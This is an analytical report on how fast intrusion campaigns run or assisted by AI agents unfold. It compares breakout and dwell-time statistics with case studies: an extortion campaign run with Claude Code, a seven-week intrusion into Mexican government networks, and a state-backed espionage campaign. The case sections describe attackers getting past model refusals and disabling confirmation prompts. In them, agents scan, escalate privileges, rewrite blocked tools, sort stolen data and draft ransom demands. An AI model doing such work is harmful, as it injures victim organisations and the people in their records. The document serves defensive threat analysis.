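# How fast intrusion campaigns run or assisted by AI agents unfold

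## How the speed of an intrusion is measured, and how fast people already were

A computer intrusion is entry into someone's systems without permission. Many intrusions are opportunistic, meaning the attacker scans the internet for a known weakness and takes whatever turns up. In a targeted intrusion, the attacker picks an organisation and wants something particular from it, such as a customer database, a ransom payment or a ministry's correspondence. For decades people did this work themselves, using scripts for the repetitive parts. Since 2025 some attackers have handed some or nearly all of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that is given tools and a goal, and chooses and carries out each step itself. Larger operations may also use an orchestration framework, software that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to several agents and tracks the results.

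Whether AI agents make intrusions faster depends on which part of the intrusion you time and how fast people were without agents. Security companies publish several measures of speed, and two of the best known moved in opposite directions in 2025.

### The stages of an intrusion

The attacker first chooses a target for its money, its secrets or its connections to others. Next comes reconnaissance, in which the attacker collects staff names, the addresses of internet-facing machines and details of the software they run. The attacker then gains a foothold, the first working access inside the target's systems. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, attributes 32% of the 2025 intrusions whose starting point investigators could identify to software flaws. Another 11% began with persuasion over the telephone, 9% with stolen credentials and 10% from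 a foothold that a different group had already established.

A foothold often gives an intruder access to little worth stealing, since it may be one employee's laptop that can reach few files beyond that employee's own. The intruder therefore tries to gain more rights on a system than the first access gave (privilege escalation) and to move from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation (lateral movement). The two tend to alternate, since an administrator's password found on the second machine may open a third. Once the intruder reaches something valuable, they find the files they want and gather them in one place (collection), then copy them out of the target's systems (exfiltration).

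After that, an extortion group encrypts the victim's machines or threatens to publish the data, and asks for money, while a spy usually stays in the network and keeps reading.

Real intrusions skip stages or repeat them. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* from CrowdStrike, a large American security company, describes a criminal group that went from taking over an employee's account to stealing data in under five minutes. The account already had access to the online applications that held the data, so the group did not need privilege escalation or lateral movement.

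### Four ways to time the same intrusion

Breakout time is the time from first access to the first lateral movement. CrowdStrike (2026) uses it as its main measure of attackers' speed because it is roughly how long a defender has to deal with one compromised machine instead of many. Dwell time, which Mandiant counts in days, is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects the intrusion.

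Two further measures matter once software does some of the work. Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of a stage to its end, including waiting. Operator time is the time a human attacker spends directing, reviewing or approving. The two are fairly close when a person does everything by hand, apart from sleep and slow downloads, but they can differ widely when an agent is involved.

An invented case shows how much the four can differ. At 09:00 on Monday, an attacker starts telling an agent which company to enter and what to look for, which takes 20 minutes. The agent does reconnaissance until 03:00 on Tuesday, when it has found credentials that should work. It then stops at an approval point, where a person must decide whether it may continue. The attacker is asleep and then busy until 13:30, then reads the findings for half an hour and approves. The agent signs in at 14:00, reaches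 a second machine at 14:40, and has located the customer database by 20:00. The attacker takes ten minutes to approve the copying, which finishes at 02:00 on Wednesday. The company's security staff notice the intrusion exactly two weeks after the agent first signed in.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First access, Tuesday 14:00 | Second machine, Tuesday 14:40 | 40 minutes |
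| Elapsed time, instructions to end of exfiltration | Monday 09:00 | Wednesday 02:00 | 41 hours |
| Dwell time | First access, Tuesday 14:00 | Detection, two weeks later | 14 days |
| Operator time | Three sessions of 20, 30 and 10 minutes | | 1 hour |

The attacker could accurately describe this intrusion as an hour's work, even though the victim's breach lasted two weeks. Elapsed time also depends on the starting point, and from first access to the end of exfiltration the intrusion took 12 hours rather than 41. Eleven of the 41 hours were spent waiting for a person at the first approval point, so a model that did its reconnaissance twice as fast might only have made that wait longer. Dwell time depends as much on the defenders as on the attacker. An alarm on Wednesday morning would have cut it from 14 days to less than one without any change in the intruder's pace.

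### How fast people were by 2025

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) put the average breakout time of criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company draws on what its sensors and threat hunters detected in customers' systems, and the average excludes state-backed spies. Mandiant's dwell times cover both spies and criminals, and come from organisations whose breaches its consultants investigated. The edition of its report after the 2025 one draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work. Mandiant publishes the median, which is the middle value when all cases are put in order.

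| Year | Average criminal breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Median dwell time, all intruders (Mandiant) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | 21 days |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 16 days |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 10 days |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 11 days |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 14 days |

The fastest recorded breakout time also fell, from 2 minutes 7 seconds in 2023 (CrowdStrike's *2024 Global Threat Report*, 2024) to 51 seconds in 2024 (CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report*, 2025). CrowdStrike describes the latest change in the average, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65% increase in speed, which is a reduction in time of about 40%. Dwell time figures go back further. Mandiant found a median of 416 days in 2011, and the median fell in almost every year until 2023.

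A practised human crew can move much faster than average. In a 2025 intrusion at an American law firm, CrowdStrike found that the intruder first tried to send files out 2 minutes and 44 seconds after a caller persuaded an employee to grant access to a workstation. A firewall blocked the attempt, but just after the four-minute mark the intruder was using another route. CrowdStrike's threat hunters spotted the activity before the exfiltration was complete. This group takes data only from the first machine and the shared folders that machine can reach. Many of its intrusions therefore have no breakout time, and they often last less than an hour.

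In a longer intrusion from the same report, members of Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for telephoning company help desks, took three hours to go from first access to copying the database that holds the passwords of an entire Windows network. A security vendor chose to display both cases, and they are surely quicker than most. They still provide a baseline for judging AI agents, because they show that people with a telephone could already steal data within an hour of entry.

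Some criminal groups specialise in gaining access to many organisations, through malicious advertisements or fake software updates, and hand that access to other groups for extortion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between first access and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Under the older arrangement, the first group offered its access on an underground market and a buyer turned up later. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, explains that the first group now often works directly with the second and installs the second group's preferred software during the initial infection. The second group then has access almost as soon as the first does, and can use it "on their own timeline". The 22-second figure therefore covers only the time until the second group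 has a connection, which may be long before anyone uses it. Criminals eliminated eight hours of waiting by reorganising their business and automating one step, which needed no AI agent.

### What a falling average leaves open

In the press release for its annual report, CrowdStrike (2026) linked the drop in breakout time, from 48 to 29 minutes, to AI-accelerated attacks, and Adam Meyers, who heads its work on adversaries, called the situation an AI arms race. The company sells AI-based defences, which is a reason to look at what its analysts wrote in the report itself.

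CrowdStrike's analysts judged that AI mainly improved established methods. Some attackers had run operations using agents with minimal human oversight, but attackers had "evidently not adopted these methods at scale". A practice that rare could hardly have moved an industry-wide average by 19 minutes. The report also gives an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", but that figure counts attacks by groups that use AI for anything, including translating a lure or inventing a job applicant, and doesn't measure how long an intrusion takes. According to Kutscher, Mandiant's investigators, who had their own set of cases, did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

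The timing fits a gradual change better than a sudden one. Average breakout time fell by 69 minutes between 2021 and 2025, and 50 minutes of that drop occurred by the end of 2024. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026), Meyers gives a more ordinary explanation, describing intruders who slip through the gaps between cloud services, identity systems and unmanaged devices. The article adds that social engineering gets them into powerful accounts sooner. An intruder who starts with an administrator's valid password has less to do before moving through the network. The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in attacks follows a similar pattern. CrowdStrike (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, where working example code was public, 88% of the exploitation it saw came within 48 hours of the code's release.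 It expects AI to shorten the gap further, but notes that the trend began before the current generation of models.

This doesn't rule out some contribution from AI. CrowdStrike documented criminals who, after gaining entry, ran AI-written scripts to extract passwords and destroy evidence, and these scripts may well have saved them minutes. A yearly average cannot separate that saving from the effect of better stolen passwords. The average can also fall because the slowest intrusions drop out, even if the typical one takes as long as before. Because agents were rare in 2025, that year's average of 29 minutes is a fair baseline for comparing agent-run cases with people using ordinary automation.

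Later editions of CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report may be less useful for this comparison. For years the reports covered only intrusions in which a person typed commands inside the victim's network, but the 2026 edition also counts automated attacks. Including them is sensible given what attackers now do, but it mixes the two groups that the comparison needs to keep separate.

Dwell time suffers even more from this weakness, because it depends heavily on whose cases one counts. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) collected three medians published in 2025: two days from the security firm Sophos, seven from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, and about 11 from Mandiant. Sophos's figure includes customers whose networks it was already monitoring, where one would expect quicker detection. The mix of crimes also matters, because ransomware is hard to miss. Mandiant's median fell from 16 days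 to 10 in 2023, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the likely reason was a rise in ransomware from 18% to 23% of cases.

### Fast entry and a long stay

An extortionist has to reveal the intrusion to be paid. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the breach from the attacker, and the median dwell time in those cases was five days. When the attacker reveals the breach, dwell time is close to how long the attack took, so an attacker who works faster will shorten it.

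Spies try to stay undetected so they can keep stealing new correspondence. They remove traces of their activity, stick to tools the victim already uses and avoid closely watched machines. In Mandiant's 2025 data, the median espionage case lasted 122 days. The median was the same for cases of North Koreans who take remote technical jobs under false identities and collect a salary for as long as they go undetected. Intrusions involving one hidden access tool, planted on network equipment that security software does not cover, averaged 393 days, according to Mandiant.

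Patient intruders can still break in quickly. CrowdStrike found that two groups linked to China began attacking a flaw in web software within 24 hours of its publication. It also describes groups linked to China as breaking into firewalls and similar devices to keep long-term access. Intruders hurry to exploit a new flaw because it is only useful until the victim repairs it, but once inside, they gain little by rushing and risk a good deal.

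Breakout time could fall in 2025 even as median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 because the breakout figure covers only criminals, while the dwell time figure covers all intruders. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, twice their share the year before. An AI agent that helped spies hide would raise dwell time even if it completed every step sooner.

Long stays also leave less evidence for the other measures. Mandiant points out that many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. If an intruder has been inside one of them for a year, the logs from the time of entry are gone, so investigators cannot establish when or how first access happened, or calculate the breakout time.

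## Two campaigns steered by a person throughout: 17 extortion victims and the Mexican government

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five state-backed hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had been using OpenAI's models. The groups researched targets and technologies, translated documents, and wrote or corrected scripts. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited, incremental help. In January 2025, Google's threat-intelligence team published a similar review of how state groups had used its Gemini chatbot. The review found that Gemini made people more productive at familiar tasks but didn't give them new capabilities. None of the three companies measured a change in campaign speed. The chatbots answered questions and people did the work on the targets' systems, so the chatbots at most shortened the preparation for each step.

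By the summer of 2025, some criminals had connected a model to their tools and let it run commands inside victims' networks. In the two campaigns below, a person gave the agent instructions throughout.

### Seventeen extortion victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal whom the company tracks as GTG-2002. This person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic said the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The company would not name them all, but it confirmed to Gizmodo that they included a defence contractor and a financial institution.

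The agent took part in every stage. For reconnaissance, it scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and sorted the weak ones by country and technology. The victims came from this scan, so targeting was largely opportunistic, though the later stages were tailored to each victim. Inside a network, the agent identified the most important servers, collected credentials and helped in real time with privilege escalation and lateral movement. When security software blocked its tools, it wrote new versions.

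The agent then copied out and sorted data, including bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents. It read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay. It wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's own figures, demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin (occasionally more), and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. For some victims, it drew up a "profit plan" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

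The person's share of the work is harder to determine. The criminal set the goal and wrote a standing file of instructions that listed preferred methods for each stage. The agent consulted this file throughout, but Anthropic says it was only a guide and that the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to enter a network, which data to take and how to word the demands. Anthropic also published simulated versions of the agent's working notes. In these, the person supplies access details, drops several targets in favour of one government financial institution, asks for repairs to broken tools, and tells the agent to move to the next victim when it has finished. The person has also switched off Claude Code's usual confirmation prompts, so individual commands run without approval. Because the notes are simulated, they illustrate the kind of direction the person gave but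 can't establish how often the person intervened.

Accounts of the campaign's length differ. Anthropic wrote that the 17 organisations fell within "just the last month". Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, and the Daily Express, relaying NBC News, spread the 17 victims over three months. The attacker
 hit a new victim about every two days by Anthropic's account, and about every five days by NBC's. The campaign could have run for three months with most of its victims in the last one, but none of the three sources reported this.

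Either way, the duration covers the whole campaign, which Anthropic stopped by banning the criminal's accounts. Anthropic published no elapsed time or breakout time for any single victim. It said the same work would be "more difficult and time-consuming" by hand, but gave no figure. The case is therefore good evidence of how many victims one person with an agent could attack, but little evidence of how fast any of them were compromised. The length of the last stage also depended on the victims, who had two or three days to decide whether to pay.

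### Seven weeks inside Mexican government networks

The second campaign is much better documented. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, announced that someone had used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into a series of Mexican public bodies. Its researchers had been looking for evidence attackers had left exposed online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), one find contained extensive conversations between the attacker and Claude. Gambit published a technical report in April.

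SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of that technical report, dates the preparation to November 2025, when the attacker set up a project, wrote prompts and approved certain types of command in advance. The intrusions ran for about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February. Other sources give different lengths because they use different start or end dates. Claims Journal, writing before the technical report, gave roughly a month from December. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gave two and a half months, which fits a count from the beginning of December.

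The attacker used two models for different jobs. During the live intrusion, Claude Code wrote and ran the commands to gain footholds, escalate privileges and move laterally. A custom program gathered technical data from 305 servers inside the federal tax authority and passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 structured reports. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the attacker then used these reports to set new tasks for Claude. Check Point considers the design similar to that of the espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in September 2025, but now used by criminals.

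Gambit also found that the attacker sent Claude Code 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions and that the agent executed 5,317 commands. That is an average of 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt. Claude Code generated around 75% of the commands the attacker ran remotely on victims' systems.

An agent may need only a few minutes to run five commands and read the results before it has to wait for the next prompt. Some runs could have been much longer than this average, but the person was evidently never away for long while a session was making progress.

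If we assume the attacker spent five minutes on each of the 1,088 prompts, reading the last result and typing the next instruction, prompting would have taken roughly 90 of the nearly 1,200 hours in seven weeks. Copying data and running the GPT-4.1 analysis must have filled some of the remaining time. Still, the attacker opened 34 sessions in about 49 days, so no new session began on at least 14 of those days.

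Some steps in those sessions took only minutes. In the attack on the tax authority, SOCRadar reports 40 minutes between Claude's initial refusal to help and its code running on a live government server. During that effort, the agent edited one attack script eight times in seven minutes. The 40 minutes exclude the preparation in November and end at the first foothold, before the attack reached the other 304 servers. Live Science describes the same 40 minutes as the time needed to overcome the model's safeguards, a slightly different endpoint.

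The attacker also lost turns to refusals later on. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, said that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to build certain tools. An attacker who is refused has to rephrase the request, try a different model or do the step by hand, all of which takes operator time. According to Claims Journal, this attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information, for instance about lateral movement.

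The campaign took weeks partly because turns were slow and partly because the attacker kept finding more to do. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that the attacker asked Claude where else government identities might be stored, which suggests that some of the later victims were unplanned. After taking the tax authority's data, the attacker built a service that could query the authority's live systems and another that produced forged tax certificates from real records. An attacker who wanted only one database could have stopped much earlier.

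### The attack framework and the water utility in Monterrey

One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, a large industrial city in northern Mexico. Gambit asked Dragos, an American company that specialises in the security of industrial systems, to help with this part of the investigation. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the company learned from more than 350 of the attacker's files, mostly AI-written scripts.

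The largest was a 17,000-line program written entirely by Claude. The attacker used it as the main framework for working inside a network after gaining a foothold. Its 49 modules each handled a particular job, such as mapping the network, collecting credentials, reading databases, escalating privileges or moving laterally. All relied on publicly known techniques. Claude added functions and fixed faults during the intrusion, depending on what had worked. Live Science describes what is probably the same program, a 17,550-line tool that passed stolen data to GPT-4.1.

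The framework saved time because once a step was built into it, the software could repeat that step on the next server without anyone writing and testing new code. Dragos estimates that Claude cut the development time for such tools from days or weeks to hours. It based the "days or weeks" on its general experience, not on timing a human programmer on the same task. A separate program, which the attacker used to control compromised machines remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

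The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. The attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Within hours of gaining access, Claude identified one server as a gateway between the office computers and the systems that monitor and control the water supply, and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and made a large automated attempt to guess the gateway's password.

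The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial controls. SOCRadar adds that lateral movement and several other approaches also failed at the utility, and credits up-to-date software, good maintenance and careful handling of credentials. The preventive measures held, and the agent's speed only meant that it ran out of options sooner. The attacker took about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids, much less than from the tax authority. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, still calls the compromise of the office network significant. It concludes that defences aimed only at keeping intruders out will become less effective and that utilities also need monitoring inside their industrial networks.

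Dragos does not present the case as an autonomous attack either. It has not seen AI agents compromise or disrupt industrial systems on their own, and it found nothing new in the techniques. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, also calls AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous", but warns that they leave utilities less time between a first compromise and possible effects on operations.

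The table collects the timings from the Mexican campaign.

| What the figure covers | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Measured by | Human-run time for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | First operations, late December 2025 | Mid-February 2026 | About 7 weeks | Gambit, via SOCRadar | None given |
| First foothold at the tax authority | Claude's initial refusal | Code runs on a live server | 40 minutes | Gambit, via SOCRadar | None given |
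| Remote-control program | Basic version | Professional version | 2 days | Dragos | None given |
| Finding the industrial gateway | Access to the office network | Claude identifies the gateway | "Within hours" | Dragos | "Considerably longer", without a figure |
| Building attack tools in general | Not stated | Not stated | Hours | Dragos | Days or weeks, by estimate |

The short times are all for single tasks, and the only figure for the whole campaign is in weeks. None of the comparisons is based on a measured human attempt at the same target.

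### The dispute over what the attacker took

Several of the supposed victims deny that they were breached. Mexico's national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected, as Claims Journal reported in February. The tax authority did not comment at first, but SC Media reported that it had also dismissed the claim.

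Gambit's April technical report kept all three on the list of victims. By its count, the attacker copied 13,800 voter-card records from the electoral institute. For Jalisco, it lists 50,000 patient records, control of 37 database servers, and hidden access tools across 20 state agencies. The most serious entry is the tax authority's, with 195 million taxpayer records.

Outside sources only partly support these claims. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which confirms that someone used Claude for the attack but not what the attacker took from the government's networks. Dragos independently examined the attacker's files but focused on the water utility. Gambit had a commercial interest in a striking story, since it published its first findings on the day it launched publicly and announced $61 million in funding. But it has a log of executed commands, while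 the institutions have offered only short denials. An organisation can also sincerely report that it found no intrusion because its monitoring missed one.

Even if Gambit is right about the victims, the headline numbers can mislead. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million taxpayer records can't each represent a different living person. They probably include companies, dead people and duplicates. Gambit estimates that the attacker could have reached "tens of millions" of the electoral institute's records, but says the attacker copied 13,800.

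Victim counts vary as well. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, based on Gambit's first findings, listed ten government agencies and a financial institution. The technical report lists nine government organisations, including the Monterrey utility. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11, plus the utility.

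OpenAI said that it had banned the attacker's accounts and that its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules. However, Gambit and Dragos both describe GPT models processing the stolen data at length. Both versions may be accurate, because a model can refuse openly harmful requests and still summarise a server's configuration, which looks like ordinary office work.

The tax authority's denial matters most for the question of speed, because the 40-minute foothold, the 305 servers and the 2,597 reports all come from its network. If the electoral institute and Jalisco were right and Gambit wrong, the count would drop from nine bodies to seven, but the timings would not change.

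### More victims for each operator

Gambit later documented two more cases in which someone used a coding agent against several organisations. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* summarises session logs from the Aurora ransomware operation, in which an operator directed the Cursor coding agent inside ten organisations between 8 April and 21 May 2026. Reuters reported at least seven confirmed breaches. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026.

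| Campaign | Organisations | Period | Average gap between new organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | At least 17 | One month (Anthropic) or three (Daily Express) | About 2 or 5 days |
| Mexican government | 9 | About 7 weeks | 5 days |
| Aurora | 10, at least 7 of them confirmed | Just over 6 weeks | 4 days, or 6 for the confirmed breaches |
| Suspected ransomware operator | 6 | Late June 2026 | 2 days or less |

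These gaps are averages over a campaign and do not measure how long any one intrusion took. An attacker may be inside several networks at the same time, and Anthropic describes GTG-2002's agent sorting data from multiple victims at once. Even so, the gaps are long for work that people can do by hand. A person working at the pace of the telephone crew that broke into the American law firm in 2025 could, in principle, steal from 17 organisations in a week.

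The steered campaigns are unusual for the amount of work behind each victim. Unlike the telephone crew, GTG-2002 and the Mexican attacker went through whole networks, wrote tools to suit them, and sorted millions of records. Anthropic and Check Point compare their output to a team's. The comparison is plausible, particularly for the Mexican attacker, who SOCRadar says had to ask Claude to explain unfamiliar systems. But no one has published how many victims a lone attacker of similar skill handled before agents existed, so the size of the gain is unknown. Live Science attributes the Mexican campaign to a small group, while SOCRadar and Check Point attribute it to a single operator. If two or three people were involved, the output per person would be less remarkable.

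How much time an agent saves also depends on whether it can read the errors its scripts produce. Claude Code could run a script on the tax authority's server, read the error and correct the script, so it made eight edits in seven minutes. In a February 2026 campaign against Brazil's financial sector, Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, saw attackers try nine successive versions of one tool over two hours, apparently because each installation failed. In an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation, Unit 42 watched attackers struggle through a series of numbered scripts before they collected the data they wanted. Their server hosted a chat page for language models, and Unit 42 concluded that they were using models to write workarounds. Each correction takes longer through a chat page because a person has to copy the script to the target and the error message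 back to the model.

A steered agent removes most of that carrying, but it still stops after a few commands and waits for its next instruction. An attacker with one victim loses that time, but one with several can direct the work in one network while data from another downloads, so the same hours of attention cover more organisations. This does little to shorten any single intrusion and may lengthen it. If an attacker splits five hours a day evenly across five networks, an intrusion that needs ten hours of direction would take ten days, however fast the agent runs its commands.

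## The espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic caught a group of spies, which it calls GTG-1002, using software that let Claude Code work for hours before it needed an answer from anyone. The attackers in the Mexican and extortion campaigns had to keep returning to the keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was backed by the Chinese state and targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic estimates that agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning, breaking in and sorting data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

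Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four, or about one target in eight. The group obtained sensitive information in some of these intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports at least 30 breached organisations, but 30 is the number of targets.

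Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, so the group could have used Claude for at most three and a half weeks after that first attack. The record of the congressional hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), is the best source for the campaign's length.

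This leaves out the time the group spent building its orchestration framework. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. Neither he nor Graham said how long it took. The framework connected Claude agents to ordinary open-source security tools and could pursue several targets at once.

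At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second in a shorter post with the same title as the full report, then corrected it the next day. Rob T. Lee repeated the wrong figure more than a month later in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, a commentary for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals.

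Even the corrected rate measures activity and is weak evidence of how quickly any intrusion advanced. It combines requests from agents working on different targets, and an ordinary network scanner also sends many requests per second without using an AI model. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests would take less than half an hour.

### Who acted and who decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did nearly all the work in the first, choosing the targets and getting Claude to take part even though Anthropic trains it to refuse such work. After that, Klein said, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

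The agents then carried out reconnaissance without human guidance. They catalogued each target's machines, studied how its users signed in and looked for weak points, keeping separate notes for each target. In one of the successful intrusions, they also mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. Klein said that Claude reported its findings and did not try to break in until a person had reviewed them.

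In the third phase, the agents looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code. A person then read their report and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. The testing already involved contact with the target's systems, so a defender might have noticed suspicious traffic before that decision.

In the fourth phase, once they had approval, the agents collected credentials inside the network, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one opened. In its general account, Anthropic says people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but in its description of this phase, it says they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to particularly sensitive systems. If the general account is right, every intrusion paused between the first machine and the second, and the breakout time included the operator's response time. If the second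 is right, the agents might have reached many machines before they had to stop.

The agents had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, they searched databases, identified proprietary information and ranked it by value to an intelligence service. People made the final decisions about what to take and what to keep.

The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside all the others. The agents recorded the machines they had found, the credentials they had collected and the methods that had worked. With these notes, sessions continued over several days, an intrusion could resume after an interruption without anyone reconstructing what had happened, and one operator could take over from another.

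Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its continuing access to other teams after the first operators had collected what they wanted. Anthropic does not say when this handover happened or what the other teams did. Intruders may therefore have stayed in the victims' networks long after the agents stopped.

Anthropic estimates that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Lee took this to mean four to six interventions in the entire operation, but Anthropic's full report describes operators starting "campaigns" by entering a target, so the number probably applies to each target. In the Mexican government campaign, Gambit counted 1,088 prompts for nine victims, or about 120 each. Anthropic's estimate isn't directly comparable because it excludes minor exchanges. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that operators also thanked Claude for information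 and asked whether it was sure of a result. Still, the difference is large enough to show that GTG-1002 directed its agents far less closely.

### Two timed steps

Anthropic's full report gives times for two steps, with the agents' work and the human review listed separately.

| Step | Clock starts | Clock stops | Agent work | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | Agent starts scanning the target | Agent has a foothold and has surveyed the internal services | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
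| Extracting a database | Agent signs in with stolen credentials | Agent has sorted the data and a person has approved what to take | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Both steps | | | 3 to 10 hours | 7 to 30 minutes |

Anthropic supplied all of these times but did not say how long either step takes when people run it. The review came partway through the first step, after the agent had tested its attack code and before it used the code to break in, and at the end of the second step.

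People spent 7 of the 187 minutes in these steps on review (3.7%) at the low end, and 30 of 630 minutes (4.8%) at the high end. These percentages assume that quick reviews went with quick agent runs and slow reviews with slow ones. If a slow reviewer had a fast agent, the share would be 14%, and in the opposite case it would be 1%.

The ranges are ambiguous. "1 to 4 hours" must either cover several intrusions or express uncertainty about the length of one. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases there were or how it measured them. Both examples also describe successful attempts, although most attempts in the campaign failed.

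The two steps also leave out credential collection and most of the lateral movement, which happened between them. Anthropic gives no times for those, so nobody can calculate a breakout time for any victim.

The end of the database step is uncertain too. The agent downloaded its results to a "local system" before a person approved the final exfiltration. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, interprets this as gathering the data in one place before sending it out (*Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, MITRE ATT&CK). If so, the exfiltration came after the timed period ended and could have taken much longer. If the local system was the attackers' own machine, the data had already left before anyone approved it.

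The telephone crew that robbed the American law firm within minutes was faster than GTG-1002's agents, but an employee had let that crew in. The agents started outside the network and had to find a flaw before they could exploit it. It would be fairer to compare them with a skilled human team attacking the same targets by the same route, but no one has published such a comparison. Anthropic says the agents completed reconnaissance in a fraction of the time a human team would need, but doesn't give the fraction.

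Lee recalls that the state-backed groups he helped investigate a decade ago took three to six months to get from first access to their goal, and that this had fallen to weeks by 2023. Comparing those months with Anthropic's 3 to 10 hours would exaggerate the speedup, because his figures cover whole operations, including any time the spies spent waiting or hiding. He also estimates that AI-driven attacks run 47 times faster than human ones, based on tests and industry averages rather than this campaign. His arithmetic is hard to follow, since he says he halved a range of 120 to 158, which would give 60 to 79, not 47.

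### Why people account for more of the effort than of the time

Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, at least twice their share of the time in the two examples. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that agents automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, while people reviewed results and gave directions in the rest. A two-minute approval can count as much as a six-hour database extraction when the measure is the number of tasks.

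The examples also include only one review each. Operators also had to choose targets, get Claude to co-operate, look through stolen credentials and investigate doubtful results. If effort is measured as working time, an intrusion with ten hours of agent work would involve about 67 minutes of human work at a 10% human share, and two and a half hours at 20%. The two examples account for at most 30 minutes of that, and the other duties could easily fill the rest.

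Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of ten. The timed examples make this plausible. If all 30 targets had gone through both steps, the reviews would have taken 3.5 to 15 hours in total, less than two working days for one person, and most targets never got that far. As in the steered campaigns, though, saving labour doesn't necessarily make any single intrusion faster.

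### The hours spent waiting for a reviewer

The review times don't include the time an agent waited for someone to start the review. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's usage logs showed activity mostly from nine to six, none at weekends and apparently none on one Chinese holiday. Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks. Anthropic cited these habits as evidence that the group was Chinese, and they are also the best available evidence of how long its agents might have waited.

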